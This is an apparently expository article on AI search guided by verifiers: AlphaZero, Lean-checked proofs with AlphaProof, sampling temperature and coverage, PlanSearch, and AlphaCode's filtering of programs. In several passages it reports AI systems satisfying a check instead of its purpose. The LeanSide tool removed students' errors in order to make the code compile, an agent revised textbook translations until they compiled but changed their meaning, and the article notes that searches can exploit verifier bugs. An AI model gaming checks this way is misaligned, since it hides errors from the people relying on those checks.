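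Their own network, trained on 15 billion move scores from Stockfish, chooses in a similar way. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

Networks without search have continued to improve. *CHSM8* reports that two of its searchless models beat ChessLFM with search in direct play, though they rated about 100 points lower against Stockfish. Search still adds strength at the top level. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that can play on its own, but its developers also put it inside the full Leela program, which then won several elite tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

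### A learned verifier and an exact one

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero evaluate positions in two ways. During the search, the network estimates a position's value quickly, but the estimate can be wrong. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead. The rules also score every completed training game, which keeps the learned values tied to real wins and losses. Many learned scorers for language models lack this advantage. The result under the rules has no errors to exploit, because winning under the rules is the goal itself.

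To save time in training, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, which could record a loss in a game it would have won. Its developers turned off resignation in 10% of games to measure what share of resigned games it could have won, and adjusted the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%. They also tested each new network over 400 games against the current best, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them. A network that was no better would pass by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero did not use this test.

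When the learned value of a losing move is too high, the search at first makes the problem worse by sending more simulations to that move. But those simulations also go deeper, where the consequences are easier to see. If the opponent has a strong reply, the search visits it more and more, and the move's average value falls. A longer search can therefore change the decision. On move 30 of a game against Stockfish, AlphaZero's search initially favoured advancing one pawn, but over a million simulations it came to favour advancing another, which AlphaZero played.

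Averaging also limits the damage from isolated errors. Suppose 100 positions lie one move ahead, 99 with a value of −0.2 and one with a mistaken value of +1. Their average is −0.19, whereas minimax would return +1 if the player could choose that position. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network, whose errors can be large and irregular. Averaging helps less if the network misjudges a whole type of position, because the errors are then all in the same direction.

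A poor prior can delay the correction. Suppose an opponent's usual reply has a prior of 90% and an average value of 0.1 for the opponent, and a much stronger reply is still untried. Suppose also that c is 1 and untried moves start with a value of zero. The search first tries the stronger reply after about 250 visits to the position if its prior is 1%, but only after nearly 12,000 if its prior is 0.1%. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, so it would miss the reply in the second case. The noise at the root wouldn't help, because the reply is one move further down.

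Correcting some errors takes a better network or more information, not just a few more moves of search. In a chess fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break, so the game is a draw despite the stronger side's large material advantage. Search may have to look dozens of moves ahead to prove the draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network without search recognizes such a position and finds the only move that draws.

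Even an accurate value is not always enough to choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues' network gives nearly the same top score to every clearly winning move, so it sometimes switches between winning plans without completing any of them. In one game, it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Such delays can turn a win into a draw, so the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gave each at least a 99% chance of winning.

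## Proof search with a formal checker

A program that searches for mathematical proofs can get an exact verdict on every finished candidate, whereas a Go program gets one only when a game ends. This is possible because software called a proof assistant can check each step of a proof written in its formal language. A candidate is a complete formal proof, and the target is the set of valid proofs of the theorem the mathematician has in mind. As with the combination lock, the check almost never accepts a wrong candidate, but the program has learned how to propose candidates instead of guessing blindly.

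### What Lean checks

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats a proof as an object that must have the right type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every part of the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program never multiplies a number by a word.

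People rarely write proof objects by hand. They build them with tactics, small programs that each carry out a step such as splitting a goal in two or solving an inequality. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the resulting object.

A wrong proof can pass if the kernel has a bug or if the proof assumes something false. Lean lets users add axioms and mark unfinished parts with the placeholder "sorry", but it can list every axiom and placeholder a proof depends on. Running the proof through a second, independently written kernel guards against bugs. The false positive rate f is therefore close to zero. But any remaining bug would let the same bad proof through every time, and a long enough search might find the bug, as searches in evolutionary mathematics have found flaws in weaker evaluators.

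### Why noisy proposals cost only time

When f is zero, every accepted proof is correct, and the success formula reduces to

success after N samples = 1 − (1 − tp)^N

where p is the chance that a sampled proof is correct and t is the chance that the checker accepts a correct one. If p is one in a million and t is 100%, the search needs a million samples on average, or about 20 selection bits. If the checker rejects half of the correct proofs, perhaps because they exceed a time limit, the search needs two million. After three million samples, it has succeeded with probability 95% in the first case and 78% in the second. Further sampling closes the gap, and in neither case does the search return a wrong proof.

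Drawing a million samples may be feasible, but for a long proof p can be far below one in a million. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the generator gets each one right a tenth of the time. Sampling whole proofs would take ten billion tries on average. If Lean could confirm each correct step, the search would need only about 100 tries at single steps. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, but a valid step may not lead to a complete proof, so a search also needs some way to tell which partial proofs are promising.

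### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof after it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explained in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search. The network reads the current hypotheses and goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

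A Go program can list every legal move, but a tactic is a piece of text, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. AlphaProof therefore samples tactics from the network, six at a time, and samples more along the most important paths. Random sampling produces the options here, whereas random playouts in Go only helped to judge moves that the program already had.

Lean runs each sampled tactic and discards those that fail. The others lead to new proof states, and the search spends most of its effort on the states that look best. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and it scores the state by the subgoal that needs the most steps. Two subgoals of five steps each therefore score better than one of two steps and one of eight. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages dividing problems evenly.

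If the network overrates a state, the search wastes time there but can't return a wrong proof. Some of the noise remains in the finished proofs. In Hubert and colleagues' supplement, AlphaProof's proof of a 2016 problem about an integral includes a case in which no real numbers exist. Lean accepts this step because it is valid, though pointless.

AlphaProof first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. To give it more practice, a language model translated about a million ordinary math problems into about 80 million formal statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, choosing between the two at random. It started with 250 simulations per attempt and increased that number by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage because they still gave AlphaProof statements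 to prove or disprove.

Lean's rules stayed the same during this training, so the improvement came from the network. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them, with Lean checking every attempt. This training changes the network's proposals for the original problem and is meant to increase p, whereas more search increases N.

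The table shows the share of problems solved at different computing budgets. The Olympiad set excludes geometry, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and budget per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
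| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's 12-hour search used 360 times as much computing as a two-minute run but solved only 44% of the Olympiad problems. If every problem had a one-in-three chance of being solved in each two-minute run, ten independent runs would solve about 98% of them, so the chance per run must be tiny for many of the remaining problems. AlphaProof solved some of these after practising on variants, although part of that gain may come from the larger budget. Practice helped much less in combinatorics, where AlphaProof solved 20% of the Olympiad problems with the largest budget, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory.

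At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. The guesses included the correct answer for all four problems, but AlphaProof found a proof for only three, after two to three days of test-time training on each. One of these was the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

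Other systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists a gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad by Aristotle, which also combines a trained model with tree search. The paper also lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

### Machine-checked research proofs in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that waves cannot stay sharply focused for long. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version a day later. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without making the proof easier for mathematicians to follow.

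In December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

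For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), independent auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files. The proof passed checks by three separate kernels, relied on only the three standard axioms, and contained no placeholders. Two preprints from 2023, written in ordinary mathematical prose, had claimed the opposite result.

The auditors also expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that such operators exist on Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a valid Lean proof about Banach spaces would have left the Hilbert space problem open. When the auditors removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed, the proof no longer compiled.

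Neither company appears to have disclosed how many attempts it sampled for these proofs. A checked proof is equally reliable whether it was the first attempt or the millionth, but without that number outsiders can't estimate p or tell how much of the result came from good proposals rather than repeated sampling. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but improved a bound on a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2% and produced a formal proof of the new bound.

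A Lean proof also covers only the theorem it states, which may be less than the accompanying paper claims. In December, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim infinitely many. Some results have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results in its October release of mathematical papers "could have issues".

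### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. All three compile:

- **Correct:** The first says that a nonempty compact set contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point.
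- **False:** The second omits the word "nonempty". An empty set has no points, so it can't contain a maximum.
- **Trivial:** The third says that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is always true, because x can be y itself.

The false version only wastes time, since it has no proof. A program that also tries to disprove statements, as AlphaProof did in training, might expose the mistake. The trivial version is more dangerous because a search would quickly return a valid proof that has nothing to do with maxima. Sampling more proofs wouldn't help, because Lean would check them all against the same wrong statement.

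Such errors have affected even standard tests. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, and reported that most of the formal versions were easier than the original problems. Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F to test AlphaProof.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems mistranslate mathematical statements into Lean. They tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. Of its translations, 198 compiled, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those, or 27%, differed in meaning from the textbook statements. One was about a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing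 only the zero matrix met the conditions, and the translated theorem was false.

The agent could see Lean's error messages and revise its translation until it compiled. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback separately, using two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 itself, to judge the meaning of each translation. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them, or 83%. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, or 63%. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled with a meaning the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Revising until the code compiles is a search that uses compilation as its verifier, even though compilation is a weak check on meaning.

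Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but stronger models reviewed the rejections and found only four real errors, about 1% of all the translations that compiled. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

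Even a 1% error rate in the formal statements can matter when the real theorems are hard. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are trivial by mistake, and that a search proves all 10 but only 1% of the other 990. About half of the roughly 20 theorems it proves will then be irrelevant, although every proof is valid.

A mistranslation can also defeat the purpose of the check. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to help assess their reasoning. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small student error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, kept the translation from compiling, and the system corrected the error while trying to make the code compile. It had been told to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. These translations are target-opposed outputs,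 because a tool for finding mistakes removed the mistakes before Lean could check the steps.

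## Sampling language models many times at different temperatures

AlphaProof can check its work after every tactic, but a language model's answer to an ordinary question usually can't be checked until it is complete, so here a candidate is a whole answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the temperature affects the choice of each one. At higher temperatures the samples differ more from one another, but each one is usually less likely to be correct.

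### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, the chance that a sample is correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and seven samples give a 95% chance that at least one is correct. If a higher temperature raises the error rate to 5%, the chance per sample falls to about 0.6%, and reaching the same 95% takes about 505 samples. At a 10% error rate, it takes about 113,000.

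Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured this kind of decline in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they asked Codex for functions that chain simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five more operations would make success 32 to 243 times less likely.

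This arithmetic favours low temperatures, but it assumes that the model's most likely choice at each step is usually right. If the most likely answer is wrong, a model at zero temperature gives it every time, like the searcher who keeps entering 0-0-0-0.

Most real problems involve both risks. Suppose a model must first choose between two approaches, and at a temperature of 1 it picks the right one only 10% of the time. It then has 99 routine steps to complete, each with one wrong option that it takes 0.1% of the time. The softmax formula gives these figures:

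| Temperature | Right approach | No slip in 99 steps | Both (p) | Samples for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 245 |
| 1 | 10% | 90.6% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 261 |

Temperatures of 0.5 and 2 do about equally badly. At 0.5 the model almost always takes the wrong approach, while at 2 it finds the right approach more often but nearly always makes a mistake later. The best temperature is about 1.2, where p is 10.1%.

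### The best temperature for one sample and for a hundred

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A version with 679 million parameters solved 16.2% of the problems with one sample at temperature 0.2 and 41.0% with 100 samples at 0.8, the best temperature for each number of samples. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% with one sample and just over 70% with 100. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) found that using the best prompt and temperature for one Codex sample lowered the success rate at 100 samples by 42.7 percentage points.

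On any single problem, however, the best temperature does not depend on the number of samples, N. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the N samples is correct, rises with p, the chance that a single sample is correct, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every N. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) uses this fact to show that the best temperature rises with N because results are averaged over easy and hard problems.

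A model might solve an easy problem 90% of the time at low temperature and 60% at high temperature, and a hard problem 0.1% of the time at low temperature and 2% at high. With one sample per problem, its average success rate is 45% at low temperature and 31% at high. With 100 samples per problem, at least one almost certainly solves the easy problem at either temperature, but the chance that at least one solves the hard problem is only 10% at low temperature, compared with 87% at high. Average coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct averaged over the two problems, is then 55% at low temperature and 93% at high. The paper proves that the best temperature never falls as the number of samples grows, provided that raising the temperature helps proportionally more on problems the model solves less often, and that average coverage has a single peak as temperature varies.

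Too high a temperature also lowers coverage. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), even a temperature of 0.8 hurt a model with 2.7 billion parameters at 100 samples. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) shows coverage rising and then falling with temperature for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At the lowest temperature, five samples solved 45.7% of HumanEval, the same as one sample. As the temperature rose, the five-sample rate climbed to 59.6% while the one-sample rate fell to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, the rates were 13.7% and 4.3%, respectively.

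### Temperature in newer models

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four small open models from the Qwen3 family at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They drew 1,024 samples per question at every setting above zero. Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, because easy questions dominate the average. But the models solved different hard questions at different temperatures. Pooling the samples from all temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points compared with using 0.6 alone, averaged over the models and five benchmarks.

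Some of that gain could be luck, since the pool contains about 12 times as many samples. On one contest question, Qwen3-4B succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 samples would still contain no successes about 14% of the time. As a control, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature for each of the 30 questions from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. This solved no more questions than 1,024 samples had, while mixing temperatures solved two more. The result makes luck a less likely explanation, though a difference of two questions is limited evidence.

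The larger run produced correct final answers to additional questions, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning behind them and marked it invalid. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 13,312 random guesses would include the right one about 13 times, and checking only the final answer would count those guesses as correct.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) argues that the best temperature depends little on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, and even less as N grows. It drew more than 119 million samples from Qwen3-8B on programming problems alone. One temperature can be the best compromise for a benchmark even if, as Wu and colleagues found, different temperatures work best for individual questions. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. Its measure of useful coverage was higher at 1.2 in 38 of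 40 comparisons, but in 25 of those 38 the quality of a single sample was lower, so a developer who chose the temperature by single-sample quality would often have ended up with less useful coverage.

### Coverage with thousands of samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, with temperature as the only source of variety. Coverage kept rising for almost every model they tried:

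| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

Pythia-160M is a tiny model, and the mathematics test checks only final answers, so lucky guesses may account for some of its 57%. Such guesses seem less common in larger models. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases. Noisy sampling also has limits, as no Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 samples.

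SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real issues from Python projects, and a candidate is a change to the code that must pass the project's tests. The 56% was well above the best result then known for a single attempt, 43%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that the model took an average of 9.9 steps per attempt, such as searching the code or editing it, at a temperature of 1.6. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

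Still, many issues had far less than a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, so progress was much slower than if every issue had had that chance. In that case, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. *More Bang for the Buck* estimates that the share of issues unsolved after N attempts shrank in proportion to N^(−0.12). At that rate, ten times as many attempts would leave 76% of the unsolved issues unsolved, and halving the unsolved share would take over 300 times as many. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, the exponent was −0.34, so halving the unsolved share would take only about eight times as many attempts.

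Iyengar derives this kind of curve from how difficulty varies across problems. If the number of problems with a success rate near p varies as p^(α − 1) for small p, the share still unsolved after N samples falls as N^(−α) for large N. A small α means that a large share of the problems have success rates close to zero.

### Why tries fail together

Samples for a given problem are independent draws, but across a benchmark their failures are correlated because samples for the same problem share its difficulty. This is why, in Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had far lower coverage than its average solve rate of 27% would suggest.

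As a simpler example with the same average, suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's problems 54% of the time and never solves the other half. Its first try on a randomly chosen problem has a 27% chance of success. If that try fails, the problem is more likely to be one the model never solves, so the chance for the next try drops to 17%. After five failures it is about 1%. Ten tries per problem give a coverage of just under 50%, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

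Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems that the first one still fails, and often it doesn't. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 competition problems. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added about five if their failures had been independent. Iyengar also compared a much more varied group of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 software tasks, and even there, all of the systems failed on the same 26 tasks.

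### Different words, same idea

Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to produce variety because it affects every token, while only a few tokens determine how a solution will go. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was at each token of its reasoning on contest problems. More than half the tokens were almost certain, and only about a fifth were very uncertain. The model did better when the temperature was higher at those uncertain tokens than at the rest. But most uncertain tokens have little effect on the approach. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of them had any role in planning. Many of the others changed only the phrasing or a detail of the calculation.

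Wang, Cassano and colleagues report the same problem in programming in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (2025). Even at high temperatures, repeated samples often differed only slightly in their code and shared the same mistaken idea. To see how much the idea mattered, they had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems that it solved sometimes but not always, and then 25 programs from each sketch. For a given sketch, the share of working programs tended towards either 0% or 100%.

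Sampling many plans can increase coverage far more than sampling many programs from one plan. Suppose a fifth of a model's plans are right, and a program works if and only if its plan is right. Writing 25 programs from one plan gives a 20% chance of success, the same as writing one program. Writing one program from each of 25 independent plans gives a 99.6% chance.

Wang and colleagues therefore built PlanSearch, which varies the plan deliberately:

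1. The model lists observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. PlanSearch forms every combination of up to two observations. Four observations give 11 combinations, including the empty one.
3. The model derives further observations from each combination, and PlanSearch combines these in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting set into a solution in words. A prompt that calls this solution wrong then produces an alternative.
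5. The model translates each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

The model still samples its text at random, but the observations are combined systematically, as with the enumerator at the lock. Many of the observations may be wrong, but they only need to lead the model to different ideas.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, PlanSearch did much better than plain sampling for most models:

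| Model | One plain sample | 200 plain samples | 200 PlanSearch samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Within each row, both methods used the same temperature, so a higher temperature cannot explain the gain. But PlanSearch used about 1,430 tokens per program, against 244 for plain sampling, and it outperformed plain sampling only when each method could use roughly 10,000 tokens per problem. It also lowered the success rate of a single sample for several models, since a wider range of ideas leaves less probability for the best one. The exception in the table, o1-mini, gained almost nothing. It is an early model that reasons at length before answering, as most of today's models do, so PlanSearch may help them less.

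Training can cause some of this sameness. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a path forks and nothing shows which branch leads to the target. The training solutions showed only the successful branch. The models learned to choose one branch very confidently, whether or not it was correct. Their single-sample accuracy kept rising, while coverage over many samples rose at first and then fell. When the training solutions ran backwards from the target, which removed the choice between branches, coverage stayed close to 100%.

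Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with grade-school mathematics. They trained models on an equal mix of solutions in words and in code. Coverage held up well when each problem came with both kinds, but fell sharply when each came with only one. Encouraging variety in the first token of the reasoning recovered some of the lost coverage without retraining, so the models had not entirely lost the other approaches.

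### Sharpening whole answers

If a model's most likely answers tend to be right, a search may do better with less noise. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

Lowering the temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers, because it sharpens each token's distribution without regard to what can follow. Suppose an answer has two words. If the first is A, only one second word is possible, and that answer has a probability of 40%. If the first is B, three second words are possible, and each of those answers has a probability of 20%. The A answer is the most likely single answer, but B is the more likely first word, at 60%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-word probabilities,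 giving weights of 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the A answer's probability falls from 40% to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives weights of 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, which raises the A answer's probability to 57%.

Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution, because computing it exactly would require an infeasible sum over every possible long answer. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The program accepts or rejects the rewrite at random. It is more likely to accept text that is more probable under the sharpened distribution, after correcting for how likely the model is to propose each version. It repeats this ten times per block, which uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This is a generate-and-test search, but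 the score comes from the model's own probabilities rather than an outside check.

The table gives single-sample accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
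| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-answer sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature, which is the simplest way to remove noise, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that sharpening gained. Karan and Du also found that, with many samples, sharpening matched the coverage of ordinary sampling on this benchmark, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had lower coverage.

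Later work is less reassuring about variety. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a loss of diversity in reasoning paths and designs a sampler to address it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines why sharpening can fail, and warns that repeated samples may settle on the same wrong answer. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one search with a flat, high-temperature distribution and another with a sharp one, and periodically proposes that they swap answers. The sharp search can then jump to a promising answer that it would have been unlikely to reach by itself.

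### When heat helps

In the example with two approaches, p is the chance of choosing the right approach times the chance of carrying it out without error. Raising the temperature helps if it increases the first chance by a larger factor than it decreases the second. Going from a temperature of 0.5 to 1 makes the right approach eight times as likely and reduces the chance of error-free execution by about a tenth. Going from 1 to 2 makes the right approach only 2.5 times as likely and cuts the chance of error-free execution by a factor of 20. So a higher temperature is most useful when the model's favourite approach is wrong but a better one is not much less likely, and when the rest of the work is short or easy enough to complete correctly despite the added randomness. If the model almost never proposes a good approach at any temperature, changing the plan or the model is a better use of the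 budget. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, likewise varied its prompts in addition to sampling at random.

Sampling at a higher temperature also requires a more accurate verifier. In the 100-step example, seven samples with a 1% error rate per step and 505 samples with a 5% error rate both give 95% coverage. But if the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 98% of the accepted answers are right in the first case and 37% in the second. High-temperature sampling is therefore much safer with a proof checker than with a few unit tests.

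## AlphaCode: a million programs filtered to ten

In programming contests, the organizers run each submitted program on hidden tests. These tests are an accurate verifier, but contestants can't use them freely because wrong submissions usually carry a penalty. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, sampled up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) simulated its entry in ten contests on the website Codeforces, where it ranked in the top 54.3% on average. Newer systems have beaten the best human contestants, but few of their developers have described each stage of the filter in as much detail.

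Here a candidate is a complete program, and the target is the set of programs that give the right output for every valid input within the problem's time and memory limits.

### From a million programs to ten

In a Codeforces problem called Backspace, someone types a string of letters, s, but may press Backspace in place of any of them. Each press deletes the last letter still on the screen, if there is one. The program must determine whether the result can be another string, t. For example, typing "ababa" with Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters gives "ba".

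AlphaCode found a correct program that works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it skips two letters of s, the one that Backspace replaces and the one it deletes.

To produce varied programs, AlphaCode wrote half of its samples in Python and half in C++. It also put random topic tags, such as "number theory" or "brute force", and a random difficulty rating in each prompt. The sampling temperature was 0.25, which corresponds to about 1.25 for an ordinary model because AlphaCode's models were trained with a temperature of 0.2.

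The tags could change a program's whole approach. On a problem with a simple number-theory solution, the "number theory" tag led to 29 correct programs and the "brute force" tag to nine. In a test of a smaller AlphaCode model with about 1,000 samples per problem, choosing new random tags for every sample worked about as well as using the problem's true tags, with solve rates of 13.5% and 13.3%. Using one random set of tags for all of a problem's samples gave 11.9%.

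AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, and fewer than 1% passed. The examples for Backspace are four pairs of strings with the answers yes, no, no and yes, so a program that answered at random would pass one time in 16. A program that only checks whether s ends with t would pass all four, but it would wrongly answer no for "abc" and "a", since typing a and b and then pressing Backspace instead of c leaves "a".

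To choose among the survivors, AlphaCode used a separate model to write new test inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but AlphaCode could still run the programs on them and group those that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, from largest to smallest, up to a limit of ten.

The table shows how far each stage narrows the options. It uses the largest model's average pass rate over 117 problems, not figures for Backspace alone.

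| Stage | Programs left | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,000,000 | |
| Example tests | about 7,300 | 7.1 |
| Clustering and choice of ten | 10 | 9.5 |
| Hidden tests, if one program passes | 1 | 3.3 |

The bits measure only how many programs a stage discards, so picking ten survivors at random would also take 9.5 bits. Li and colleagues compared solve rates with and without clustering to find out whether it selects programs well.

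### Why clustering helps

Correct programs for a problem like Backspace all give the same outputs on valid inputs, while wrong programs can fail in many ways. Suppose 7,300 programs pass the Backspace examples. Of these, 4,000 wrongly check only the end of s, 365 are correct, and the rest make hundreds of other mistakes, none shared by more than 100 programs. Ten random picks would include a correct program about 40% of the time. With clustering, the first program submitted would have the common mistake and the second would be correct.

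Weaker example tests let more wrong programs through, so choosing at random wastes more submissions on copies of the same mistake. Clustering uses one submission per mistake, however many programs share it. The new inputs don't have to be valid, since they only need to make different programs behave differently. But clustering fails if ten or more mistakes are each more common than the correct answer, or if the new inputs don't separate a wrong program from the correct ones.

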